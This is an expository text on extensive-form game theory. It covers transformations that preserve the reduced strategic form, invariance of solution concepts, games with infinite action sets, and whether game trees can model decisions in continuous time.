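Thompson's result concerns the reduced strategic form, which merges any two strategies of a player that give everybody the same payoffs whatever the other players do. Two finite trees in which no play meets an information set twice have the same reduced strategic form, apart from the names of the strategies, if and only if one can be turned into the other by repeatedly applying four kinds of transformation.

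Adding one superfluous move turns one version of the entry game into the other. After "stay out", we give the incumbent a choice that makes no difference, and we hide from the incumbent which node the game has reached.

```
Entrant
 |-- stay out --> Incumbent*   fight (0, 2)     accommodate (0, 2)
 |-- enter -----> Incumbent*   fight (-1, -1)   accommodate (1, 1)
```

The argument for treating these two trees as the same game is that the incumbent loses nothing by not knowing whether the entrant has entered. Its choice matters only if the entrant has entered, so it can choose as if entry had occurred.

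An interchange of moves reverses the order of two choices in the tree when neither player sees the other's choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. The incumbent now moves without seeing the entrant's choice, so we can put the incumbent first.

```
Incumbent
 |-- fight --------> Entrant*   stay out (0, 2)   enter (-1, -1)
 |-- accommodate --> Entrant*   stay out (0, 2)   enter (1, 1)
```

Coalescing combines two consecutive decisions by the same player into one. An entrant who first chooses between staying out and entering, and then picks a plant, makes the same decision as one who chooses among "stay out", "small plant" and "large plant". *Extensive Games with Imperfect Information*, a chapter of Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook, explains that a rational player must work out what they would do after entering before they can compare entering with staying out.

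The last transformation, inflation–deflation, concerns what players remember about their own moves. Suppose a player chooses L or R and then l or r. If she remembers her first choice, she has two information sets at the second turn. Deflating the game merges them into one, which makes her the forgetful player from the earlier discussion of memory. The player who remembers has eight pure strategies, but each includes an instruction for an information set that its own first move rules out. Ignoring those instructions reduces the eight to the same four strategies the forgetful player has: L then l, L then r, R then l, and R then r.

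A long chain of transformations can turn a tree into a very different one. Osborne and Rubinstein start with a game of perfect information in which the two players make at most three moves. They use five superfluous-move transformations, one interchange, one inflation–deflation and six coalescings to turn it into a single simultaneous choice.

Thompson's four transformations do not cover chance moves. Kohlberg and Mertens later added two that do, essentially coalescing and the addition of superfluous moves, applied to nature. *Game Transformations and Game Equivalence* (de Bruin, 1999) proves in a uniform way that all six preserve the reduced strategic form.

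### Keeping the players' memory

Inflation–deflation is the hardest of the four to accept, because forgetting can matter to players who randomise separately at each turn. The penalty shoot-out described earlier has the same reduced strategic form whether or not the shooter remembers the first choice, but it has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies only if the shooter remembers.

Osborne and Rubinstein offer a reading that makes the transformation harmless. An information set may represent only what the situation reveals, and players can add whatever they remember, so the merged set doesn't describe a forgetful player. This reading would also remove the absentminded driver and every other forgetful player from the theory, which seems a lot to give up for one transformation.

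Elmes and Reny (1994), in *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, argued that inflation–deflation changes the strategic features of a game, and showed that it isn't needed for games with perfect recall. They kept interchange and coalescing unchanged but had to modify the addition of superfluous moves. Under the usual rule, the parts of the tree that follow a superfluous move are identical copies, and matching nodes in the copies belong to one information set, so a player who makes the move and acts again later has forgotten that choice. Thompson could repair this by inflating the game, but without inflation the rule for adding moves has to preserve perfect recall by itself.

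With this change, three transformations are enough to turn any finite game with perfect recall into its reduced strategic form, and every intermediate game has perfect recall. *The strategic equivalence of extensive form games revisited* (Kasberger, 2013) replicates the result.

### Should the solution depend on the tree?

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, list three conditions that seem necessary for an equilibrium to be self-enforcing. It should agree with backward induction, survive the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and be invariant, meaning it does not depend on which of several equivalent trees the modeller draws. Their solution is a set of equilibria rather than a single equilibrium.

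Osborne and Rubinstein use the game with two plants to show that sequential equilibrium fails the invariance condition. In the tree above, where the entrant chooses once among three options, "stay out, fight" is part of a sequential equilibrium. If the entrant builds a small plant by mistake with probability ε and a large one with probability ε², an incumbent who sees entry becomes nearly certain that the plant is small as ε shrinks. Fighting is then the best reply, so the entrant is right to stay out.

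Now let the entrant make the same decision in two steps.

```
Entrant
 |-- stay out ................................................. (3, 3)
 |-- enter --> Entrant
                |-- small plant --> Incumbent*   fight (0, 1)   share (0, 0)
                |-- large plant --> Incumbent*   fight (1, 0)   share (5, 1)
```

At the second step, the large plant gives the entrant 5 if the incumbent shares and 1 if it doesn't, while the small plant gives 0 either way. In a sequential equilibrium, the entrant must therefore plan to build large. Small mistakes can no longer support (3, 3), because as they vanish, nearly all entrants have large plants. The incumbent then shares, so the entrant expects 5 and enters, and the only sequential equilibrium payoffs are (5, 1). The second step also starts a subgame, so subgame perfection alone excludes (3, 3).

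The entrant has the same options in both trees, but according to Osborne and Rubinstein, the incumbent's belief has a different basis in each. In the two-step tree, the relative probability of the two plants comes from a rational choice between them. In the one-step tree, choosing either plant is a mistake, and the mistake that lowers the entrant's payoff less need not be the more likely one.

I think this example favours Kohlberg and Mertens.

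The (3, 3) equilibrium depends on the incumbent attributing entry to the small plant, which no sensible entrant would build. Splitting the entrant's decision only makes this easier to see. We can also reach (5, 1) from the table. The small plant gives the entrant less than the large one in every column, so we can delete it. Sharing then gives the incumbent at least as much as fighting in every remaining row, and more against a large plant.

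The table also gives a reason to reject the empty threat in the first entry game. Accommodating is never worse for the incumbent than fighting, and it is better if the entrant enters. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson generalise this idea in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*. They identify a property of subgames and information sets, called strategic independence, that the reduced strategic form preserves. They then use this property to define subgames and information sets from the table alone. In the entry game, the incumbent's choice matters only in the row where the entrant enters, so the incumbent can choose as if the entrant had entered. A table can therefore support much of the reasoning that Selten thought required a tree.

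Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler (1972) gave a harder case for invariance, which Osborne and Rubinstein retell. The numbers are Player 1's payoffs, and Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 wins.

```
Chance
 |-- 1/2 --> Player 2*   a (6)   b (0)
 |-- 1/2 --> Player 1
              |-- a --> Player 2*   a (2)   b (0)
              |-- b --> Player 2*   a (0)   b (2)

* These three nodes form one information set.
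```

| | Player 2: a | Player 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: a | 4 | 0 |
| Player 1: b | 3 | 1 |

Suppose Player 1 is cautious and wants the highest guaranteed average payoff. In the table, the cautious choice is b, which guarantees 1. In the tree, Player 1 knows when moving that chance chose the lower branch. On that branch b guarantees nothing, and the cautious choice is to toss a coin between a and b, which guarantees an average of 1. If we add a superfluous move for Player 1 on the upper branch, Player 1 no longer knows which branch chance chose, but the table stays the same.

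However, the conflict comes from the rule of caution. A player who maximises expected payoff and thinks Player 2 chooses a with probability q prefers a exactly when q is above 1/2, both before the game and on the lower branch. For such a player, the knowledge missing from the table makes no difference here.

Osborne and Rubinstein object more broadly that all four transformations assume players who are indifferent to how a problem is presented. Psychologists have found that small changes in presentation can dramatically alter people's choices, and in the experiments on hidden moves, the order of play mattered too. This evidence is a good objection to using invariance to predict behaviour, but a weaker one to using it as a standard of rationality. Perea states in *Transformations of Games* that invariance is desirable if one believes that the transformation leaves the game's strategic features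 unchanged.

### Behavioural equivalence

Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, compare trees that don't yet have payoffs. Each cell of a tree's table holds a terminal node instead of a list of payoffs. They merge two strategies of a player only if both lead to the same terminal node whatever the other players do. Kuhn had shown that this happens exactly when the two strategies allow the player to reach the same information sets and choose the same actions there. Two trees are behaviourally equivalent if their merged tables are the same except for the names of strategies and terminal nodes.

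The two versions of the entry game are not equivalent in this sense. The original has three terminal nodes, and the version with a superfluous move has four. The new table therefore distinguishes an incumbent who sees entry from one who doesn't, which the table of payoffs did not do because two of the four nodes happen to have the same payoffs.

For finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves, Battigalli and colleagues prove that two trees are behaviourally equivalent exactly when coalescing, interchanging and their reverses can turn one into the other. Because they allow several players to move at one node, their version of interchanging can also make hidden sequential moves simultaneous. Applying the two operations in any order until neither is possible always gives the same smallest tree. A table of payoffs doesn't determine a unique smallest tree. *Compactification of Extensive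 Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* (2019) builds on this result and focuses particularly on the order of information sets, which interchanging moves can disturb.

The one-step and two-step trees of the game with two plants are still behaviourally equivalent, although their sequential equilibria differ. Battigalli and colleagues have in mind solution concepts that require a player to choose well only at information sets that the player's own strategy allows the game to reach. Under these concepts, an entrant who stays out doesn't need a plan for the plant's size. They can still rule out (3, 3) in both trees if the incumbent assumes that the entrant is rational as long as the entrant's moves are consistent with that assumption. A small plant earns 0 and staying out earns 3, so a rational entrant who enters must have built a large plant.

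Even behavioural equivalence may treat as the same situations that players regard as different. Battigalli and colleagues note that when two players move in sequence without seeing each other's choices, only the first mover can fear or hope that someone is spying on them.

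## What changes when players have infinitely many actions?

Players in Kuhn's poker choose between two actions at a time. Economists usually let a firm that sets a price or a quantity choose from a continuum, meaning every real number in some range. Most of the finite definition still applies. A node is a history, an information set is a group of one player's nodes, and payoffs are assigned to plays. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2013), in *Large extensive form games*, give a definition with no finiteness assumptions, under which the players' strategies still lead to exactly one outcome, a property that can fail in continuous time.

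Unlike a game with a continuum of actions, a finite tree also guarantees a best choice at every node, probabilities over strategies, and a way to form beliefs after events of probability zero.

### A leader and a follower

Two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses a quantity q₁, and the follower sees it and chooses q₂. The price is 12 − q₁ − q₂, and production costs nothing.

The follower's profit is q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest at q₂ = (12 − q₁)/2. The leader's profit is then q₁(12 − q₁)/2, which is highest at q₁ = 6. In the only subgame perfect outcome, the leader produces 6, the follower produces 3, the price is 3, and the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

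Now suppose the firms can produce only whole units. If the leader's quantity is odd, (12 − q₁)/2 falls halfway between two whole numbers, and the follower does equally well with either. For example, if the leader produces 7, the follower can sell 2 units at a price of 3 or 3 units at a price of 2, and earns 6 either way. The leader earns 21 in the first case and 14 in the second.

| Leader's quantity | Follower's best replies | Leader's profit |
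|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 or 4 | 20 or 15 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 2 or 3 | 21 or 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 or 2 | 18 or 9 |

The outcome therefore depends on how the follower plans to break ties. If the follower answers 7 with 2, the leader produces 7 and the profits are 21 and 6. If the follower answers both 5 and 7 with 3, the leader produces 5 and the profits are 20 and 12. If the follower breaks every tie against the leader, the leader produces 6, as it does when quantities are continuous.

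These extra equilibria come from the grid, and their outcomes approach that of the continuous game as the grid gets finer. If quantities come in steps of h and the grid includes 3 and 6, one extra equilibrium has the leader producing 6 + h and the follower 3 − h, with profits of 18 + 3h and 9 − 3h. For h = 0.01, those profits are 18.03 and 8.97. Other ways of breaking ties give other equilibria, but at h = 0.01 the leader produces between 5.77 and 6.25 in all of them.

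### When a finer grid doesn't help

Grids work well in games like this one, where the players move in turn and see everything. *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games of Perfect Information* (Hellwig, Leininger and colleagues, 1990) uses them to prove that equilibria exist. According to *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves* (Harris, 1990), if the equilibrium paths on finer and finer grids converge in such a game, the limit is an equilibrium path of the continuous game.

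Hidden information can break this link. *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals* (Myerson and Reny, 2020) gives an example in which nature secretly picks 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, while Player 1 picks a number x from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees x if nature picked 1 and x² if nature picked 2, and then guesses nature's pick. Player 2 gets a payoff of 1 for a correct guess, and Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 whenever Player 2 guesses 1.

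Suppose Player 1 can pick only tenths. If Player 1 picks 0.9, Player 2 sees either 0.9 or 0.81. If the signal is 0.9, nature must have picked 1, because the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, is not a tenth. Player 2 then guesses "1", so Player 1 can earn at least 1/4. If Player 1 could pick any real number, Player 1 would switch to the square root of 0.9, produce the signal 0.9 three times in four, and earn at least 3/4.

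The grid's solution is therefore not even approximately an equilibrium of the continuous game, in which Player 1 earns 0 in every Nash equilibrium. A finer grid has the same problem, since it always has a largest number below 1. Myerson and Reny conclude that nobody has found a general method for choosing a good grid. A modeller who uses a grid should at least check whether a player would prefer an action that is not on it.

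### Missing best choices

The leader has a best quantity because profit changes continuously and the range of sensible quantities includes its endpoints. Without such conditions, a best choice may not exist. In a game that Abraham Wald published in 1945, two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Every number loses to almost all the others. Randomising doesn't help, because any ordinary probability distribution puts nearly all its weight on numbers below some bound, and the opponent can name a number above it.

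Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game in which players choose once, simultaneously, has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if it has finitely many players, continuous payoffs and compact action sets. An interval is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints.

Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, drop these conditions and instead let players randomise with a wider class of probabilities. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Khan and colleagues require this only for finite lists. A player in Wald's game can then give each whole number probability zero and the set of all whole numbers probability one, in effect naming a number larger than any particular number. With such strategies, every game with bounded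 payoffs has a Nash equilibrium.

When both players do this, the winner depends on whose number we fix first. If we fix Player 1's number, Player 2's is larger with probability one, and vice versa. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by selecting equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game. If both players may name numbers up to n, both name n and tie, so the limit is also a tie.

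Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, point out that nobody can construct an explicit example of these probabilities. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that a theory of such games is consistent than for advising players.

### Measurable strategies

In a finite game, a pure strategy can be any function from information sets to actions. When players choose from a continuum of actions, the expected payoff of some of these functions is undefined. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) uses ultimatum bargaining as an example. Player 1 offers a share x between 0 and 1, and Player 2 accepts if x belongs to some set A. If Player 1 draws the offer uniformly at random from the interval, the probability of acceptance is the length of A. But some sets are so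 irregular that they have no length, and if A is one of them, the probability of acceptance is undefined.

Game theorists therefore allow only measurable strategies. In this example, A must be a Borel set, which is a set built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The restriction has nothing to do with what Player 2 knows or can do, but any acceptance rule that a negotiator would write down satisfies it.

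Mixed strategies cause a harder problem, because they assign probabilities to whole functions of this kind. In 1961, Robert Aumann showed that one cannot in general define probabilities on the set of all measurable functions so that the event "a randomly drawn function accepts a randomly drawn offer" always has a probability.

In *Mixed and Behavior Strategies in Infinite Extensive Games* (1964), Aumann put the randomness outside the strategies. Before play, the player spins a roulette wheel that gives a number ω between 0 and 1, and then acts according to a measurable function of ω and whatever they learn during the game. For example, Player 2 could treat ω as the smallest offer they will accept. They would then accept an offer of 0.3 with probability 0.3, as under the behaviour strategy that accepts each offer x with probability x. Aumann's extension of Kuhn's theorem relies on this device.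 Heymann and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for continuous action sets that represents information without a tree.

### A dog race with no equilibrium

Subgame perfect equilibria can fail to exist even when action sets are compact, payoffs are continuous and the players see all earlier moves. The trouble needs only a few simultaneous choices, a situation that economists call almost perfect information. Harris gives this example:

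1. Two gamblers, A and B, choose doses a and b between 0 and 1 of a drug. Two greyhounds, C and D, each receive the total dose a + b.
2. The greyhounds see the dose and choose finishing times between 0 and 1. The winner's payoff is twice its own time. The loser's payoff is 1 − (a + b)(1 − its own time). Each dog would like to run slowly and still win.
3. Two referees see the times and separately name a winner. They prefer to name the faster dog and are indifferent after a tie.

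Gambler A wins 1 if both referees name C and loses 1 otherwise. The same rule applies to Gambler B with D. The size of each gambler's own dose is then subtracted from their payoff.

If the total dose is positive, the dogs randomise over times between 1/2 and 1, and a tie has probability zero. The referees agree, each dog wins half the time, and the gamblers get −a and −b. A gambler can therefore do better by halving any positive dose, so both doses would have to be zero in equilibrium.

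With no drug, both dogs finish at exactly 1/2 and tie. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two referees name C. Gambler A then gets 2pq − 1 and B gets 2(1 − p)(1 − q) − 1. Neither payoff can be negative in equilibrium, since a gambler could get almost 0 by giving a tiny dose. For A, this requires pq to be at least 1/2, so p and q are each at least 1/2 and (1 − p)(1 − q) is at most 1/4. B's payoff is then at most −1/2, so the game has no subgame perfect equilibrium.

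Both referees see the dogs' random times, so the times work like a shared coin toss. As the dose shrinks, the times cluster around 1/2, and at a dose of zero they no longer provide any shared randomness. Myerson and Reny call this strategic entanglement, in which later players coordinate on fine details of earlier random play that disappear in the limit.

Letting the referees watch a real coin toss after a tie solves the problem. Each gambler then gets 0 without any drug. Harris, Reny and Robson (1995) proved in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* that public random signals restore the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in a large class of games. They also found a simpler counterexample with only two stages.

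However, Myerson and Reny warn that public signals can add equilibria that are not even approximate equilibria of the original game. Some games don't need the signals because nature's moves already provide enough randomness. He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information*, proved existence without signals when nature moves at each stage and no single outcome of its move has positive probability. (Stages with only one active player are exempt.) Barelli and Duggan (2021), in *Subgame-perfect equilibrium in games with almost perfect information*, showed that players in such games can condition on nature's moves instead of the signals without changing anyone's expected payoff.

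*Equilibrium existence for large perfect information games* (Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, 2016) proves that an equilibrium exists when players move one at a time, see all earlier moves, face no chance moves and have continuous preferences. This holds even with infinitely many actions and no last move. With chance moves, an equilibrium can fail to exist even if players move in turn, as in a five-stage game by Erzo Luttmer and Thomas Mariotti that He and Sun discuss.

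### Approximately optimal play

Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium uses strategies that give every action a positive probability, so that play can reach every information set. No such strategy exists when a player has a continuum of actions. At most ten actions can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. Bayes' rule then gives 0/0 at nearly every signal, including signals that the players expect to see.

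Myerson and Reny replace exact optimality with approximate optimality. Their definition has two parts.

- In a **conditional ε-equilibrium**, no player can gain more than ε by changing the rest of their plan after any set of signals that has positive probability.
- In a **perfect conditional ε-equilibrium**, we must also be able to pick any finite list of signals, apart from a negligible set, and change the players' strategies and nature's probabilities as slightly as we like so that every signal on the list has positive probability and the changed strategies are a conditional ε-equilibrium of the changed game.

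In a finite game where every chance move has positive probability, a strategy profile passes this test for every ε above zero if and only if it is part of one of Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibria.

The squared-number game shows how the test works. Suppose Player 1 picks 0 and Player 2 always guesses "2". To test the signal 0.25, let Player 1 pick 0.25 by mistake with small probability δ, its square root 0.5 with probability δ/3, the square root of 0.5 with probability δ/9, and so on. The signal 0.25 then comes from x = 0.25 with probability (1/4)·δ and from x = 0.5 with probability (3/4)·(δ/3). These are equal, so Player 2 is indifferent and guessing "2" is fine. Myerson and Reny's 2018 slides support this equilibrium with the same chain of square roots. On a grid the chain has to stop somewhere, which is why the grid gave the wrong answer.

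Nature's probabilities must change too, as a second example shows. Nature draws a number uniformly from 0 to 1. Player 1 chooses either −1 or a number x from 0 to 1, and the payoff is the negative of that choice, so −1 is always best. Player 2 sees nature's number if Player 1 chose −1, and otherwise sees x. Player 2 wants to answer −1 if Player 1 chose −1, and 1 otherwise.

Player 2 should answer −1. But suppose we test the signal 0.3 by letting only Player 1 make mistakes. Nature draws exactly 0.3 with probability zero, so if the signal 0.3 has positive probability, it must come from Player 1, and Player 2 should answer 1. The same argument applies to every other signal, so no equilibrium passes the test. If nature can also produce 0.3 by mistake with a small probability, and Player 1 makes the same mistake much more rarely, Player 2 can still answer −1.

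Allowing nature to slip creates another problem. In another of Myerson and Reny's games, nature draws two independent numbers from −1 to 3. Player 1 sees only the first and chooses −1 or 1. Player 2 sees that choice, but neither number, and chooses −1 or 1. Player 1 wants the two choices to match, and Player 2's payoff is their own choice times the second number. That number averages 1, so Player 2 should choose 1 and Player 1 should do the same. Yet the definition also allows a solution in which Player 1 almost always chooses −1 and Player 2 always chooses the opposite of Player 1. This is because nature may slip by drawing −1 twice, and Player 2 may take a choice of 1 as a sign that this happened. Myerson and Reny therefore restrict which slips the modeller allows, for example to independent ones. This works, but the modeller must then specify more than the game itself.

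Strategic entanglement can keep the strategies from converging as ε goes to zero. Myerson and Reny therefore define the solution as a limit of probability distributions over outcomes, and this limit may be only finitely additive. They prove that such a solution exists in a large class of games in which payoffs are continuous and each signal shows a player some of the earlier actions and chance outcomes exactly.

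### Noisy observation

Greinecker and colleagues (April 2026) build on this definition but attribute the problem to information that changes abruptly. In their simplest example, Ann picks a number a from 0 to 1 while Bob picks 0 or 1. Ann then sees the product of the two numbers and guesses Bob's. She pays a, and loses a further 1 to Bob if she guesses wrong. Any positive a, however small, reveals Bob's number, but a = 0 reveals nothing. Ann can therefore always do better than any positive number by picking a smaller one, but if she picks 0, Bob can choose unpredictably and she has to guess blindly. As a result, the game doesn't even have a Nash equilibrium.

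Myerson and Reny therefore study games in which players see earlier actions only through noisy signals, whose probabilities change continuously with those actions. This condition makes tests at a suitable dense collection of events sufficient. In one of their games without it, two players who see each other's moves both earn 1 only by matching a number that nature has shown them, yet choosing at random passes a test of this kind because an exact match has probability zero. Games that meet the condition have sequential equilibria, which consist of actual strategies with ordinary probabilities. The main loss is that the definition gives no useful beliefs in the limit, although Kreps and Wilson valued beliefs as a way to judge whether an equilibrium is plausible.

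The class excludes the quantity-setting game, because the follower there sees the leader's quantity exactly, but it includes a version in which the follower sees the quantity with a small error. Suppose the follower in that version is sure that the leader produces 6, and so produces 3. The leader's best quantity against 3 is 4.5, so it would gain by producing slightly less than 6, which the follower would hardly notice. Giovanni Maggi showed in 1999 that the only Nash equilibrium quantities without randomising are the ones the firms would produce if they chose simultaneously, which here are 4 each, with profits of 16.

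But if the error is small, this equilibrium depends on an unreasonable reply by the follower. If the leader produced 6, the follower would see a signal close to 6, which a quantity of 4 could never produce, and a sensible follower would respond with about 3. Greinecker and colleagues prove that when the error is small enough, the leader's expected profit in every sequential equilibrium cannot be much below its profit under exact observation, which is 18 here. The firms must randomise to achieve this.

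### Games without a last move

A game can also be infinite because it never has to end. Two firms may compete every month, or two negotiators may keep rejecting each other's offers. Some plays then have no terminal node, so the modeller assigns payoffs to infinite plays. The payoff is usually a discounted sum, in which a profit received one round later counts δ times as much, with δ below 1. Barelli and Duggan show that, in games with almost perfect information, every bounded continuous payoff function on infinite plays can be written as a discounted sum, as long as each round's payoff may depend on the whole history.

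Without a last move, players cannot reason backward from the end. But if the distant future matters little enough (a condition called continuity at infinity), we can confirm that no player has a better plan by checking that none gains from changing a single choice and then returning to the original plan. The condition matters even when each move offers finitely many actions. A player who may stop in any round t for a payoff of 1 − 1/t, and who gets 0 for never stopping, has no best plan because stopping one round later always gives a higher payoff.

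Suppose the two firms choose quantities simultaneously every month. The one-month equilibrium is 4 each, for profits of 16. If each produced 3 instead, both would earn 18. They can sustain this by planning to return to 4 forever if anyone deviates. The best deviation is to produce 4.5, which earns 20.25 once and 16 a month afterwards, so cooperation is worthwhile if

18 ≥ 20.25(1 − δ) + 16δ,

which means that δ must be at least 9/17, or about 0.53. If everyone knew which month was the last, both firms would produce 4 in that month, and therefore in every month before it.

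Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model combines an infinite horizon with a continuum of offers. Two players take turns proposing how to split a dollar until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies both payoffs by δ. The only subgame perfect equilibrium gives the first proposer 1/(1 + δ) of the dollar, or about 50.25 cents when δ = 0.99.

If the players can divide the dollar only into whole cents, every split is an equilibrium at δ = 0.99. Suppose both players always propose 90 cents for Player 1 and 10 for Player 2, and reject anything worse for themselves. If Player 2 offers Player 1 only 89 cents, Player 1 can refuse and get 90 a round later, which is worth 89.1 now. The argument works for any split, because a player never loses more than one cent by waiting a round, and one cent is the smallest possible concession.

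## Can a game tree describe decisions in continuous time?

The firms in the previous section competed every month without end, but each month had a next one. If firms can change their output at any instant, no moment has a next one. For example, there is no first moment after noon, because there is always another time between noon and any later time. Economists still use continuous time because calculus often gives exact solutions and players can react to each other without delay. But a complete plan may not determine what happens.

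### Two rules without a definite result

Suppose one player chooses 0 or 1 at every time t ≥ 0. A play is a function f that assigns an action f(t) to each time t. It follows a rule if, at every t, f(t) is the action the rule prescribes given the player's actions before t.

Rule A is "play 1 if you have played 1 before, and otherwise play 0". Playing 0 forever fits it. But for any number r ≥ 0, so does the play that is 0 up to and including time r and 1 at every later time:

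- At any time up to r, the player has never played 1, so 0 is correct.
- At any time t after r, the player has already played 1 at every time between r and t, so 1 is correct.

A continuum of plays therefore fits Rule A, one for each r. The player follows the rule in each of them, because there is no first time at which the player chooses 1.

Rule B is "play 1 if you played 0 throughout some interval just before now, and otherwise play 0". No play fits it. Suppose a play f did, with f(t) = 1 at some time t after 0. Then f was 0 throughout some interval just before t. At any time s inside that interval, the player had also played 0 just before s, so f(s) should be 1, but it is 0. So f must be 0 at every time after 0. But then the player has played 0 just before each of those times, so f should be 1 at all of them, which is a contradiction.

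Both rules work if the player moves only at times 0, 1/10, 2/10 and so on, and holds each action until the next move. Rule A then gives 0 forever, and Rule B alternates between 0 and 1.

Rule A has the same form as the most common punishment plan in repeated games. The two firms from the previous section each produced 3 units and planned to switch to 4 forever if anyone deviated. In continuous time, this plan also fits a play in which both firms produce 3 up to and including noon and 4 at every later time. At any moment after noon, each firm is following its plan, because the other has already deviated. Kern (2014), in *Four Essays on Decision and Game Theory*, makes the same point about a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the two strategies fit more than one play, the pair has no well-defined payoff, even if every play does.

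*Continuous Time Game Theory* (Stinchcombe, 2013) describes a two-player relative of Rule B. Player 1 wants to differ from what Player 2 has just been doing, and Player 2 wants to match what Player 1 has just been doing. On a time grid their actions cycle, but in continuous time no play fits both strategies.

This problem can arise even without a continuum of times. *Strategies in Stochastic Continuous-Time Games* (Kamada and Rao, 2023) gives an example in which each player's rule is to act at any of the times 1, 1/2, 1/3, … if nobody has acted before. Nobody can act at 1/5, because somebody should already have acted by 1/6, and the same argument excludes every other time. But if nobody ever acts, everyone has broken the rule. The contradiction arises because the sequence has no earliest time, even though there are gaps between its times.

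### Three requirements

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger list what a game must satisfy before players can evaluate their strategies:

1. For every outcome, some combination of strategies leads to it.
2. Every combination of strategies leads to some outcome.
3. No combination of strategies leads to more than one outcome.

A modeller can turn a tree into a payoff table only if all three requirements hold. Rule A would put infinitely many outcomes into one cell of the table, and Rule B would leave a cell empty. The first requirement always holds under Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger's definition, because the definition excludes absentmindedness, which would break the requirement.

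A tree can represent decisions in continuous time if each node is a set of outcomes. Suppose each outcome, or play, is a function that assigns action 0 or 1 to every time, and all such functions are possible. The node at time t on the play f contains every play that agrees with f before t. Choosing an action at this node keeps only the plays in it that have this action at time t. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show that this construction meets their conditions on trees and choices, so the rules are complete.

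However, no node in this construction has a next node. In a finite tree, an action leads to a particular later node. Here, choosing 0 at time t leaves all plays that agree with f before t and equal 0 at t. No node equals this set, because every later node also fixes what happened during some interval after t.

This also explains Rule A. A player can play 0 forever or switch from 0 to 1 after time r. The player chooses 0 up to and including r in both plays. At every later time, the two plays are already at different nodes, so the tree contains no node at which the player chooses between them.

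### Which trees meet the requirements?

A tree ensures all three requirements, whatever the players observe, exactly when it has two properties.

- **Up-discreteness:** any collection of nodes along a single play has an earliest node.
- **Regularity:** every node after the root either has an immediate predecessor or consists of exactly the outcomes that all the nodes before it have in common.

The continuous-time tree is regular. None of its nodes after the root has an immediate predecessor, but the node at time t contains exactly the plays that belong to all earlier nodes on its path. It is not up-discrete, because the nodes after noon have no earliest member. (Kern reports that a 2011 comment corrected one condition in the definition of a game, because some of the published results failed as originally stated.)

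A node therefore doesn't need an immediate predecessor, but the players always need a next node. Suppose two people talk at times 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, then each choose an action at time 1. They act after infinitely many rounds of talk, none of which is the last. Every strategy combination still gives exactly one outcome, because each round has a next round and time 1 comes directly after all of them. Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart studied games of this length.

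Regularity rules out a different fault, in which one strategy leads to two endings. Suppose a player can stop or continue in each of infinitely many rounds, and the game has two possible endings for a player who always continues. If no node comes between the rounds and the endings, nobody chooses between them, so "always continue" leads to both.

Finite games, infinitely repeated games and Rubinstein's bargaining game satisfy a stronger condition. Every node where someone moves, apart from the root, has an immediate predecessor, and stepping back from one immediate predecessor to the next reaches the root after finitely many steps.

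Much of the difficulty comes from players reacting to what they see. If players know only the time, a strategy assigns an action to each time, and the players' strategies together determine exactly one play. Kern notes, as do Kamada and Rao, that continuous-time models are easier to define when players observe each other's actions imperfectly.

### Time as an infinitely fine grid

*Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time* (Simon and Stinchcombe, 1989) proposes treating continuous time as discrete time with an infinitely fine grid. Players may use only strategies whose outcomes converge as the grid gets finer, to a limit that is the same for every sequence of grids. That limit is the outcome in continuous time. Rule A gives 0 forever on every grid, so its limit is also 0 forever. Rule B alternates faster and faster as the grid gets finer and has no limit, so players may not use it.

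Kamada and Rao describe the restrictions behind this result. A strategy may make only a limited number of moves in any finite period. If the other players stop moving, it must lead to a definite play. It must also prescribe the same action after two histories that contain the same moves at nearly the same times. A unique outcome does not require the last condition, but that condition connects continuous time to the grids.

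A Prisoner's Dilemma shows how close this connection is. Two players interact from time 0 to time 1. Each earns 3 per unit of time if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other loses 1. If the time is divided into N equal steps, both players defect at every step in an exact equilibrium, just as the two firms would never cooperate if they knew which month was the last.

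Now suppose both players plan to cooperate until somebody defects. A player's best deviation is to defect only at the last step, which gains 1/N. With 1,000 steps that is 0.001, so permanent cooperation is nearly an equilibrium. Simon and Stinchcombe prove that if approximate subgame perfect equilibria on finer and finer grids approach a combination of continuous-time strategies, and the possible gains from deviating shrink to zero, the limit is an exact equilibrium. Permanent cooperation is therefore an exact equilibrium in continuous time. Conversely, under weak conditions, every subgame perfect equilibrium in continuous time has an approximate equilibrium close to it on any sufficiently fine grid.

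The method depends on accepting approximate equilibria, because both players defect throughout in every exact equilibrium on any grid. Rosu (2006), in *Multi-Stage Game Theory in Continuous Time*, calls the framework intuitive but very hard to work with, especially when players randomise.

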